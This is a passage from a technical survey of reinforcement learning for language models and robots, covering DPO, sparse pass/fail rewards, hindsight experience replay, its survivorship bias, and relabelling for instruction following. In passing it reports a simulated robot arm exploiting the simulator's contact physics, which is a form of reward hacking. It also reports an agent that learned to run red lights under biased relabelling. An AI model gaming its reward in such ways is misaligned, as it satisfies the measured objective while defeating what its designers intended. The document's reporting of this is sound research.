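With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, one extra point of score multiplies a response's probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Spread evenly over a 40-token response, that raises each token's probability by about 28%.

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But we can rearrange the formula to give the score in terms of the policy:

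$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO therefore puts the policy in the reward model's place and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

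where $y_w$ is the response people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. This needs only the probabilities that two models give to two existing texts. There is no separate reward model or critic, and the policy writes nothing during training. Each update pushes up every token of the preferred response and pushes down every token of the rejected one, with more force when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. As with RLOO, any opening that the two responses share cancels out.

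Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. However, a fixed set of pairs gives no feedback on new kinds of response the policy starts to favour. In Ahmadian and colleagues' tests, DPO trailed RLOO with four samples by 2 to 11 percentage points.

DPO never sets out to assign credit to tokens, but a later paper argues that it does so anyway. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, split the log-ratio into one term per token. At the optimum, and with no reward before the end of the response, each earlier term satisfies

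$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

This is the change in value that defined a token's advantage earlier, except that $V^*$ is the value under the best policy, with the KL penalty included. Perfect DPO training would thus recover every token's credit from comparisons of whole responses.

To see whether real models come close, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000. The researchers changed a correct summary so that the offer became $250,000 and the entry-level job became a management position. The model's per-token terms picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere. The result is encouraging, but the example was hand-picked, and the paper calls for larger tests. It also does not establish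 how much data a model needs before its token-level credit becomes reliable.

### When every attempt fails

All of these methods learn from differences between responses. A reward model nearly always supplies some, but an automatic check that marks answers right or wrong may not. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, give the chance that a group of $N$ attempts contains both successes and failures, when each attempt succeeds with probability $p$:

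$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a success, so the model must write about 1,000 responses to get one such group. In that group, GRPO gives the lone success an advantage of +3.87 and each of the 15 failures −0.26. In the other 98.4% of groups, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A critic would not help with these groups, because once it has correctly learned to predict failure, another failure has an advantage close to zero.

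Such groups are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used set of 17,000 mathematics problems, and all 32 attempts failed on more than half of the problems. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups produced no gradient at the worst point of training. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems with no correct attempt correlated at −0.86 with performance across checkpoints. This correlation does not show that failed groups cause poor performance, since a weaker model will also fail more problems.

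The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It samples 16 responses per problem, discards any problem that the model got entirely right or entirely wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME with plain GRPO, 42% with four other improvements, and 50% when dynamic sampling was added. *DAPO* focuses mainly on problems that had become too easy, because their growing number left fewer useful problems in each batch.

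Dynamic sampling fills each update with informative groups, but it does not help the model solve the problems that get discarded. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) notes that a fixed group size means the hardest problems will almost certainly be discarded, and takes more samples where they are needed. The model may be able to solve some of these problems, since 16 failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 17%. However, in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the extra sampling used more compute without improving accuracy. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid this extra compute by predicting a problem's difficulty before the model attempts it.

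Other methods get more out of rare successes. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) enlarges the advantage of correct responses to hard problems. Zhu and colleagues have the model try again from partway through an earlier attempt. If one or two of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the model continues from the opening of a successful one, and if six or seven succeed, it continues from the opening of a failed one. Both changes move the success rate towards 50%, and the update ignores the reused tokens. On a benchmark of real software repairs, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the best score of a baseline with DAPO-style filtering in about half the time, although the comparison does not include repeated training runs. The method still discards groups in which all eight attempts fail.

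For those problems, Qu and colleagues found that the usual ways of encouraging exploration failed. Rewarding more random token choices made the model's output increasingly random without helping it solve more problems. When easier problems were added, the model improved on those first, then levelled off on the hard ones at a lower level than it reached by training on hard problems alone. Showing the model the first part of a human-written solution and letting it finish did work. Training mixed these assisted problems with the originals, and the gains carried over to unassisted attempts. On a set of hard problems, the share that the model could solve in 16 tries rose by 10%. The initial success that made learning possible depended on solutions that people had to supply.

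Another option is to look for differences among the failures. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its correct responses from its wrong ones, then ranks failed responses by how far they lie in that direction. Results on reasoning tasks improved in all three repeats of the experiment. However, such a ranking may reflect something other than progress. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) describes "phantom advantages", which arise when developers add small bonuses to a pass/fail reward. Suppose four wrong answers earn bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for their formatting. GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation and produces advantages from −1.34 to +1.34, as large as those for real successes. The paper therefore recommends filtering groups by whether the answers were right, not by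 whether the total rewards differ. Relabelling, covered in the coming sections, also extracts a signal from failures, but it changes the task instead of the score.

### How much one score can teach

A pass/fail mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the response, and it carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of one in eight, the average is 0.54 bits per attempt. At one in a thousand, it is 0.011 bits, so one bit takes almost 90 attempts. The essay *bits per sample* contrasts this with supervised learning, where the model is trained on the right answer. If the model had given that answer a probability of one in a thousand, the answer provides about 10 bits.

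Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates the total information that whole training runs provide. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each yields at most 320,000 bits, and the 5.3 million attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero yield at most 5.3 million. A small change to the model should be enough to store so little information. The company tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added weights. With about 3 million added weights, a model with 8 billion weights learned as well from reinforcement learning as it did when all its own weights were trained. This fits the estimate, but it shows only that the required change was simple and doesn't measure how many bits the model absorbed.

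Yet reinforcement learning can produce large gains within a few dozen updates. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, suggests that the few bits in each reward have a large effect because all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text does not. It points out that training a model to imitate its own successful responses provides a signal at every token but works less well. The essay acknowledges that reinforcement learning's gains depend on pretraining having already brought the model close enough to the desired behaviour for some attempts to succeed.

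Theoretical work also distinguishes the effect of a late score from the effect of a rare one. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from final outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on every step, up to a factor that grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. It suggests that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that training a system to check an $n$-step chain of reasoning takes $n/\ln n$ times as many examples with feedback on outcomes alone as with feedback on every step. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The difference is modest for short responses but could become serious for agents that act over thousands of steps. The 2025 proof also assumes that the training data adequately cover the situations and actions that a good policy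 would need. When the model almost never succeeds, its own attempts may not provide that coverage.

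## Hindsight experience replay on a robot arm

A robot learning to push a block to an exact spot misses on nearly every attempt at first, so it rarely earns a reward, much like a language model given a problem it almost never solves. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented a way to learn from these misses. Hindsight experience replay (HER) takes the record of a failed attempt and replaces the intended goal with one that the attempt reached. They compare this to a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it still teaches the player how to hit that spot.

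### Flipping bits

The OpenAI team first tried HER on a toy task. The state is a row of $n$ bits, and each action flips one of them. Every episode has a random starting row and a random target row, and lasts $n$ steps. The reward is −1 at each step unless the row matches the target. With 40 bits there are $2^{40}$ possible rows, about 1.1 trillion, and only the target earns more than −1. An episode passes through at most 41 rows, so a learner acting at random hits the target at most once in about 27 billion episodes.

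Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that standard algorithms are bound to fail beyond 40 bits. In their experiment, DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm best known for learning Atari games, solved the task only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows. With HER, the same algorithm solved it for up to 50 bits, or about a thousand trillion possible rows. They note that bonuses for exploring would not help, because the learner already visits plenty of different rows and there are too many to search.

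HER can succeed without searching them all because what it learns about one target applies to others. Suppose a row of four bits starts at 0000, the target is 1011, and the first two flips produce 0110. Under the original target, both flips earn −1. If we make 0110 the target, the second flip earns 0, and both flips changed a bit that differed from the target. A network that receives the row and the target together can learn to flip the bits that differ, even for targets that never came up in training.

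### One value function for every goal

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of giving a network the goal as an input. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's roots to Leslie Kaelbling, who proposed in 1993 that a learner should use each step of experience to update its values for every goal. A 2011 system called Horde learned many value functions in parallel, one for each goal.

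Schaul and colleagues replaced such collections with a single value function $V(s,g)$ that covers every state $s$ and goal $g$. Nearby goals tend to have similar values, so a network that learns this function can estimate values reasonably well for goals it has not trained on. In the video game Ms Pacman, for example, they treated eating each pellet as a separate goal. A network trained on 29 pellets approximated the values for five others well. Goals in entirely new places were harder. In a maze with four rooms, a network trained only on goals in three of them scored 24% for goals in the fourth, on a scale where random movement scores 0% and perfect behaviour scores 100%.

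To choose actions, the learner needs a value for each one, $Q(s,a,g)$. When action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, training moves $Q(s,a,g)$ towards

$$r_g(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g)$$

where $r_g(s')$ is the reward for reaching $s'$ when the goal is $g$, and $\gamma$ is the discount. Schaul and colleagues applied this update to recorded steps paired with randomly chosen goals, so the practice of swapping goals is older than HER. But an episode rarely reaches a goal chosen at random. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, point out that, in a noisy environment with $n$ dimensions, the chance of ending up within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given goal shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^n$. In their own test, learning without HER had already failed at six dimensions. HER avoids this problem by choosing goals that the episode did reach.

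### The algorithm, and one failed push

HER repeats five steps:

1. Choose a starting state and a goal, and have the policy act towards that goal, with some random variation in its movements.
2. Store every step of the episode in a memory called the replay buffer, along with the goal and the reward.
3. Choose another goal, one that the episode reached later on.
4. Copy the stored steps, replace the goal in each copy with the new one, and recompute the reward.
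5. Train on random samples from the buffer, which now holds both versions.

In the pushing task, a robot arm has to move a 5 cm wide box to within 7 cm of a target on a table. The gripper can move up to 5 cm in each direction per step. Real episodes last 50 steps, but this example uses four. The box starts at (−10, 0), in centimetres from the middle of the work area, and the target is at (10, 5). The gripper first moves behind the box, then pushes it off course, and the box ends up at (3, −8). HER makes the box's final position the new goal.

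| Step | Box after the step | Distance to (10, 5) | Original reward | Distance to (3, −8) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−10, 0) | 20.6 cm | −1 | 15.3 cm | −1 |
| 2 | (−6, −1) | 17.1 cm | −1 | 11.4 cm | −1 |
| 3 | (−1, −4) | 14.2 cm | −1 | 5.7 cm | 0 |
| 4 | (3, −8) | 14.8 cm | −1 | 0 cm | 0 |

The movements are the same in both versions. The goal influences which actions the robot chooses, but not how the box responds to them, so the relabelled steps still accurately show what those actions do.

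If every episode earned only −1s, the learner would come to expect −1 at every future step, whatever it did. With the discount of 0.98 that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, every action would have a value of −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50, and the learner could not tell good actions from bad ones. In the relabelled episode, if the box can stay near the new goal, step 3 has a value of 0, step 2 has a value of −1, and step 1 has a value of −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. Step 1's value is now far higher than −50, even though the box had not yet moved.

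HER turns this example into a success, but the reward still has to propagate back to step 1 through the value function. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) report in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from OpenAI, that slow propagation of rewards to earlier steps often limited how quickly HER learned. Relabelling therefore makes rewards less rare, but they are still delayed.

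### What relabelling requires

The method needs a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input, and a function that takes any state and returns a goal which that state achieves. For the arm, this function returns the position of the box. The software must also be able to recompute the reward for any goal, which here means measuring a distance. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen.

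HER requires an off-policy algorithm because the policy's goal was (10, 5) when the arm pushed the box to (3, −8). If the goal had been (3, −8), the policy might have produced quite different actions. The update to $Q$ is still valid because it depends on where an action led, not on which goal the policy was given. But PPO needs a fair sample of the current policy's recent actions, and the recorded actions are no longer a fair sample once the goal changes. Plappert and colleagues describe relabelled data as extremely off-policy and list combining HER with PPO as an open problem.

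It is easy to tell which goal a state achieves when goals are coordinates. Matthews and colleagues point out that this is harder for many everyday goals. Many arrangements of a room satisfy "fold the laundry", and any one of them may satisfy several other goals too. Matthews and colleagues built a network for a version of the game Craftax with 512 such goals, which outputs values for all the goals at once. Updating every goal this way slowed training by only 34% compared with updating one, and was 264 times faster than relabelling each step with every goal in turn. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels a robot's failures with the tasks they did accomplish, expressed as written instructions.

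### Pushing, sliding and picking up

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested HER on a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the sliding task, the target was out of reach, so the arm had to hit a puck so that it stopped within 20 cm of the target. In the pick-and-place task, the arm had to grasp a box and lift it to within 7 cm of a point in the air. They trained the arm with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy algorithm that learns a value network and a policy that chooses movements with high predicted values.

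Without HER, DDPG solved none of the three tasks. With an added bonus for reaching rarely visited states, it made some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly, averaged over five training runs. HER also helped when the target was the same in every episode, but learning was faster with varied targets, even when only one target mattered. The arm also learned to press the box into the table so that the simulator's contact forces would push it out onto the target, and the team added a penalty to prevent this.

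The pick-and-place result depended on starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) did not start any episodes this way, and HER failed every time. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that these starts were unnecessary if some targets were on the table and others in the air.

This dependence arises because relabelling can use only outcomes that the robot has produced. If the gripper never touches the box, the only goal the episode achieves is the box's starting position. Every relabelled reward is then 0, and the episode contains no information about how to move a box. Romio and da Silva (2026) report a similar difficulty in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, with a hierarchical learner, which builds long behaviours from shorter skills.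 On tasks that involved moving objects, it succeeded less than 11% of the time with standard HER. Creating two sets of substitute goals raised this to as much as 90%.

### Which goals to choose

The simplest way to choose a substitute goal is to take the final state of the episode, as in the example above. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared this with choosing random states from later in the same episode, from anywhere in it, or from all of training so far. Every strategy except choosing from all of training solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. Only choosing later states from the same episode also solved sliding almost perfectly, and it worked best with four or eight substitute goals for each original one. With four, 80% of the training data has a substitute goal. Beyond eight, performance fell because too little of the data still had its original goal.

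The usual alternative to relabelling is a *shaped* reward, which gives partial credit for progress, such as moving the box closer to the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards based on distance, and DDPG failed on every task with each of them, whether or not it used HER. They suggest that such rewards differ too much from the test of success. The rewards also penalise clumsy pushes, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

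Shaped rewards did better in later experiments. On a similar set of tasks, Plappert and colleagues found that DDPG without HER generally learned more easily from distance-based rewards than from pass/fail ones. With HER, it could learn from either but did better with pass/fail rewards, perhaps because the value network then has a simpler function to learn. In *RoboBallet* (2025), where several robot arms were trained to work around one another, HER performed about as well as a carefully tuned shaped reward, without the need for that tuning.

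Plappert and colleagues also tried HER on a simulated hand with 20 independently controlled joints. DDPG alone often learned nothing. With HER, it learned at least partly successful ways of turning a block, an egg and a pen, although the pen kept slipping and that task remained unsolved.

### The physical robot

Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm without further training, and it succeeded in two of five trials. The policy had learned from exact positions in simulation, so small errors in locating the real box made it fail. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

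The test had only five trials, and it was less demanding than it may appear because the policy did not have to respond to what the real box did. A separate network estimated the box's position from a camera image at the start of each trial. The policy then controlled a simulated arm, and the physical arm copied its joint angles. The test still showed that movements learned with HER could work on real hardware.

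### When outcomes depend on chance

Relabelling can mislead the learner when luck affects the outcome. Plappert and colleagues imagine an action that sends the robot to a random place and ends the episode. The place it reaches becomes the substitute goal, so in hindsight the action looks like a perfect way to get there.

Suppose there are 100 possible places and the robot jumps equally often for every goal. A jump's true chance of reaching any given goal is 1%. But with four substitute goals for each original one, 80% of the records for a given goal are relabelled, and all of those are successes. The other 20% succeed 1% of the time, so the success rate in the data is about 80%. If reaching the goal is worth 1 point, discounted by 0.98 per step, the jump appears to be worth 0.79. A reliable walk of 20 steps is worth 0.67, so the robot will choose to jump. More data will not correct the error,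 because new episodes are relabelled in the same way.

Blier and Ollivier proved that HER overestimates the value of such an action, and in their experiments it learned to choose that action every time. They also proved that HER has no such bias when each action has only one possible outcome and every goal can be reached from every starting state. This helps explain why HER worked so well on the simulated arm.

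*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes the error as survivorship bias. If a car runs a red light and gets across, the relabelled record shows a success at reaching the far side. If it doesn't get across, HER replaces the goal with the place where the car ended up, so no relabelled record shows a failure to reach the far side. In one of the paper's simulations, HER learned to run red lights.

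They also worked out the size of the distortion. Among records relabelled with goal $g$, the apparent probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$P(s'\mid s,a,g) = \frac{P(g\mid s')}{P(g\mid s,a)}\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

where $P(g\mid s')$ is the chance that HER will pick $g$ as the substitute goal once the robot has reached $s'$, and $P(g\mid s,a)$ is the same chance before the outcome of the action is known. (The full formula also takes account of the original goal and the number of steps left.) In the example with 100 places, the first chance is 1 and the second is 1/100, so the true probability of 1% appears to be 100%.

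USHER corrects for this by giving less weight to lucky steps. Weighting cannot restore unlucky outcomes that are missing from the relabelled data, so USHER also trains on goals chosen at random. In a simulation where wind could blow a thrown ball off course, USHER succeeded 75% of the time and HER 55%. On a physical robot that had to drive around obstacles, USHER reached six of ten goals and HER reached four, a difference too small to be strong evidence that USHER is better. USHER matched HER on the standard arm tasks, which involve no randomness, but needed about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

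Plappert and colleagues had warned that such weights could make training very noisy. Schramm and colleagues therefore limited how far the weights could move from 1, and found that a range of roughly 0.77 to 1.3 performed best. Such a narrow range reduces noise but cannot fully correct a hundredfold error. Blier and Ollivier's alternative drops relabelling and calculates the effect of extremely rare rewards directly. It is unbiased but noisier than HER.

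Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, attributed the bias to a different cause. They argued that a policy given the substitute goal would probably not have chosen the recorded actions, so relabelling overstates how likely those actions are. To correct this, they made rewards higher for relabelled steps than for real ones, which sped up learning on two simulated tasks. However, Blier and Ollivier's proof shows that this mismatch does not by itself bias an off-policy learner. When outcomes depend partly on luck, higher rewards for relabelled successes should make the overestimate worse. The faster learning may simply be due to a stronger reward signal.

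Researchers are still working on the problem, especially for robots that learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot test whether a lucky route works again. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teleporter that leads to a place one step from the goal half the time and ten steps away the other half. With a discount of 0.99, entering it is worth 0.938. A method that joins recorded steps as if the robot could choose where it lands gives it a value of 0.980, which is the value of always taking the short route. *GTRL* instead averages over the possible outcomes and corrects relabelled goals with weights similar to USHER's, calculated from its existing value network. It had the highest average success rate among the methods tested on 19 tasks.

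*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. One of its test mazes contains two "black holes" that each send the robot to one of three exits at random. The planner avoids an area if any recorded route through it ended somewhere the robot couldn't reach the goal from. This keeps the robot from relying on a lucky exit, but it can also rule out a good route because of a very unlikely dead end.

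## How language model fine-tuning compares with multi-goal robotics

Hindsight relabelling works for a robot arm because a push that misses the target spot still leaves the object somewhere, and software can measure where. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats the instruction as the goal, like the robot's target spot, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. On this view, an instruction-following language model is already a goal-conditioned policy, and a response that fails one instruction may fulfil another.

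Some text tasks closely resemble multi-goal robotics tasks. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trains a model on multi-step arithmetic problems whose prompts contain a target. When the model's steps lead to a different result, the method writes that result into the prompt as the new target and treats the attempt as a success. For example, if the target is 24 and the steps correctly produce 22, the same steps are a correct answer for a target of 22. The achieved goal is a single number, as easy to read as a coordinate, but most instructions have no such number.

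### A misplaced block and an overlong summary

Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to (10, 5), in centimetres, and the block stops at (4, −3), which is 10 cm away. Plappert and colleagues' version of the task has a tolerance of 5 cm, so the reward is −1. Relabelling the push means copying the block's final position into the goal and measuring one distance, which is now 0 cm, so the reward becomes 0. The robot could also be given this new goal in the original task, since any point on the table can be a target.

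Suppose a language model has to summarise the post about the first date in one sentence, and writes "I'm 20 and have a first date tomorrow. It's at the beach. Any tips?" A program that counts sentences finds three and gives a reward of 0. If we change "one sentence" to "three sentences" in the instruction, the reward becomes 1. Someone might well ask for a three-sentence summary, so the new instruction is as realistic as the new position of the block.

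But only the block's position matters in the pushing task, whereas the number of sentences is a small part of what makes a good summary. If the model had written "It's in the mountains", the program would still have counted three sentences, and training on the relabelled example would have made the false detail more probable along with the rest of the response. Relabelling safely also requires checking that the response follows the rest of the instruction, and accuracy is much harder to check than length.

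*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) divides each instruction into a task description and a list of constraints. Code checks constraints such as length and format, and a second language model judges those such as style and coherence. The method then deletes the constraints that a response missed and keeps the ones it met. In this example, it would delete "in one sentence" rather than replace it with "in three sentences". Deletion doesn't require knowing what the response did instead, but the new instruction is less informative because a summary of any length satisfies it. The method would also miss a false detail unless one of the constraints covered accuracy.

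The two failures also differ in how much they need relabelling. An untrained arm almost never gets the block within 5 cm of the target. A fine-tuned language model asked to write one sentence often succeeds, and comparing its successes with its failures already provides a training signal. Long lists of constraints can make success rare for language models too. If a model meets each constraint 70% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of five constraints 17% of the time and all of ten only 2.8% of the time. With ten constraints, a group of eight attempts contains no success 80% of the time, so relabelling is more useful there.

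### Agents that follow written instructions

Two projects from 2019 share features with both multi-goal robotics and language model fine-tuning. Their agents moved around simulated worlds, and their goals were written instructions.

*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adds a teacher to hindsight experience replay. When an episode ends, the teacher describes in words what the agent achieved, and the method stores the episode again with that description as the goal and a reward of 1. If the instruction was to go to the armour and the agent reached a blue torch, the new instruction is "Go to the blue torch". The teacher could be a person, but in the experiments it was a program that read the simulator's internal state. Chan and colleagues found that the agent also needed negative examples, so a second teacher named something the agent had not reached, and the method stored the episode with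 that goal and a reward of 0.

One of the test environments was a room from the video game Doom. The agent saw only the screen image and could turn left, turn right or move forward. In a large room with seven objects, DQN alone reached the right object 8% of the time, while DQN with the teachers (ACTRCE) reached it 80% of the time. Another test used a simpler layout with five objects, but each instruction combined two tasks, such as going to a torch and then to a pillar. DQN alone completed 12% of these instructions and ACTRCE completed 97%, although each figure averages only two training runs.

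This success came from giving instructions in words as well as from relabelling. When Chan and colleagues replaced each instruction with an arbitrary code that shared no words with the others, the agent did just as well on single errands but completed only 24% of the double ones, with the same teachers. Words let the agent reuse what it has learned. It learns about both "red" and "torch" from an episode that ends at a red torch, and both words appear in many other instructions. With arbitrary codes, the agent has to learn every combination separately. The agent that read words also completed 83% of double errands whose instructions it had not seen in training.

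The agent learned about as well when the teacher stopped giving descriptions after the first 1% of training, though in runs of millions of frames even 1% is a lot for a person to write.

Such a teacher has to know what happened. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) replaces the teacher with a network that learns to write the descriptions. When the agent carries out an instruction, the instruction correctly describes what it did. HIGhER uses these successful episodes to train the network to produce the instruction from the final state. When the agent fails, the network writes an instruction that matches what the agent did instead, and HIGhER stores the episode as a success at the new instruction.

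The agent acted in a 10 by 10 grid containing ten objects. An instruction such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball" gave an object's size, shade, colour and type, and the episode ended when the agent picked up any object or after 40 steps. DQN alone was still close to random behaviour after five million steps, with a success rate of about 10%. With a perfect teacher, it reached 40%. HIGhER came close to 40%, even though only about 20% of its descriptions were correct when first used, and only 78% by the end of training.

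A separate test helps explain why wrong descriptions did so little harm. Cideron and colleagues took a perfect teacher's descriptions and gave each of the four attributes in them a 50% chance of being swapped for a wrong one. The whole description was correct only 6% of the time, but the agent still performed 80% as well as it did with perfect descriptions. On average, two of the four attributes were right, and the agent could learn from those over many episodes.

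The learned describer needs some successes before it can describe anything (Cideron and colleagues waited for 1,000), whereas relabelling with coordinates needs none. HIGhER also cannot generate instructions such as "Do not pick the red ball", because one final state is consistent with many prohibitions.

Robots can now learn without early successes if a pretrained model relabels their failed attempts. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and colleagues gave a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, a video of a robot's failed attempt and had it write an instruction that the attempt fulfilled. They tested this on a physical arm that had to put a green container in a bowl and at first always failed. The arm often grasped a roll of tape instead, so the model wrote labels such as "pick up the tape". After 160 attempts, the arm succeeded 56% of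 the time, compared with 22% for GRPO without relabelling.

### The comparison point by point

The table separates two uses of language models that can be confused because the word "instruction" is used for both. In one, a program or a judge can decide whether a response meets a stated requirement. In the other, the aim is a response that people prefer, as in standard RLHF.

| | Robot arm | Agents in simulated worlds | Text with checkable requirements | Text that people should prefer |
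|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is a goal? | A position for the block | A written instruction, such as "Go to the green torch" | A requirement, such as "in one sentence" | A high score, with no fixed line for success |
| Who can tell which goal an attempt achieved? | The simulator | A program or a learned describer | Code for length and format, a judge for style | Often nobody, because there is no clear alternative |
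| Is the reward cheap to recompute? | Yes, from one distance | Yes, from the simulator's records | Yes with code, less so with a judge | Yes, but scores for different prompts are not comparable |
| How often does the untrained policy succeed? | Almost never | About 10% of the time or less | Often with one requirement, rarely with many | Scores vary from the start |
| Do outcomes depend on chance? | Very little in simulation | Very little | Not within one response, but users' replies vary | The same, and people also disagree in their judgements |
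| Does reaching one goal help with another? | Yes, especially nearby positions | Yes, through shared words and movements | Sometimes | Unclear |

The analogy fails in the last column. A robotics goal is a test that each state passes or fails, but a reward model returns a number, and no particular number counts as success. Scores are also only comparable within a single prompt, because their zero point is arbitrary and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, can differ from prompt to prompt.

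Suppose the three-sentence summary scores −0.2 under the original instruction and 0.5 after relabelling. The summary might suit the new instruction better, or the reward model might score every summary higher when the prompt includes "three sentences". Scoring other summaries under the new instruction would help distinguish these explanations. Xu and colleagues do something similar for the robot arm. They write one new instruction for each group of eight attempts and score all eight against it, because GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group.

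When a response fails at an aim such as "be helpful", there is also no obvious alternative aim that it did achieve. If a model gives a vague answer to a question about a leaking tap, we could relabel the question as "Explain vaguely how to fix a tap", which is accurate but not something a user would ask for.

Practising unwanted goals can help an agent learn the wanted ones. Chan and colleagues tested this in a grid world with coloured goal tiles and patches of lava. With six patches of lava, the agent reached the right tile 80% of the time if the teacher also described its falls into lava ("Reach red lava"), and 63% if the teacher described only arrivals at goal tiles. In another test, an agent learned the real goals faster after training for five million frames with descriptions of unwanted outcomes alone. Walking into lava and walking to a goal tile require the same steering, which the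 agent had to learn from scratch. A fine-tuned language model can already write fluent sentences on any subject, so practising vague answers would probably teach it little that it needs for writing helpful ones.

Even when an alternative goal exists, identifying it takes more work with text than in robotics. *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels the failed runs of language models that use tools, accepts a new goal only if the observations from the run support every factual claim the goal implies and two judge models are each confident that the run achieved it. This requires several calls to large models, whereas robotics can use a distance calculation, and two judges that make the same mistake will still accept a bad label.

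An action's outcome is more predictable in text generation than in robotics. Adding a token has only one possible outcome, which meets the main condition of Blier and Ollivier's proof that relabelling is unbiased. Text fits their other condition, that every goal stays within reach, less well, because a model can't take back sentences it has already written. In a dialogue, however, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* notes that what happens next depends on the person's reply.

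In this 2026 paper's terms, the user's behaviour is part of the environment. Suppose a model asks a vague question and the user happens to mention their budget. Relabelling the exchange as a success at "Find out the user's budget" would credit the question for a lucky result, just as relabelling credits a robot that jumps to a random place for getting there.

Whether practising one goal helps with another is less settled for text than for robots. *VerIF* (2025) trained models on five types of constraint, including length, format and style. The models improved on most constraint types in a common benchmark, including some absent from training, but gained more on the types they had practised. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) built a test from new constraints and found that most models had overfitted to a small, familiar set. Practising three-sentence responses may therefore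 help a model write one-sentence responses without helping it meet unrelated requirements.

*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) is a theoretical study of a learner that receives no rewards, only a teacher's description of each response. It measures the learner's total shortfall from the best possible responses over all its attempts. In the worst case, where the description of one response reveals almost nothing about the others, this total grows with the square root of the number of possible responses, so a hundred times as many possible responses makes it ten times larger. The number of possible texts is astronomical, but if a few known features of a response determine how the teacher will describe it, the total depends on the number of features instead.

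### Describing and grading

A relabel can describe what an attempt did or only grade how well it went. For the block, "(4, −3)" is a description and "10 cm from the target" is a grade. The description gives the block's exact position, but the grade is the same for every point 10 cm from the target, whether the block stopped too far left or too far right. For the summary, "in three sentences" is a description, while "wrong" and "a score of −0.2" are grades. Zhang, Liu and colleagues use grades, because their new instructions depend only on whether the answer was correct.

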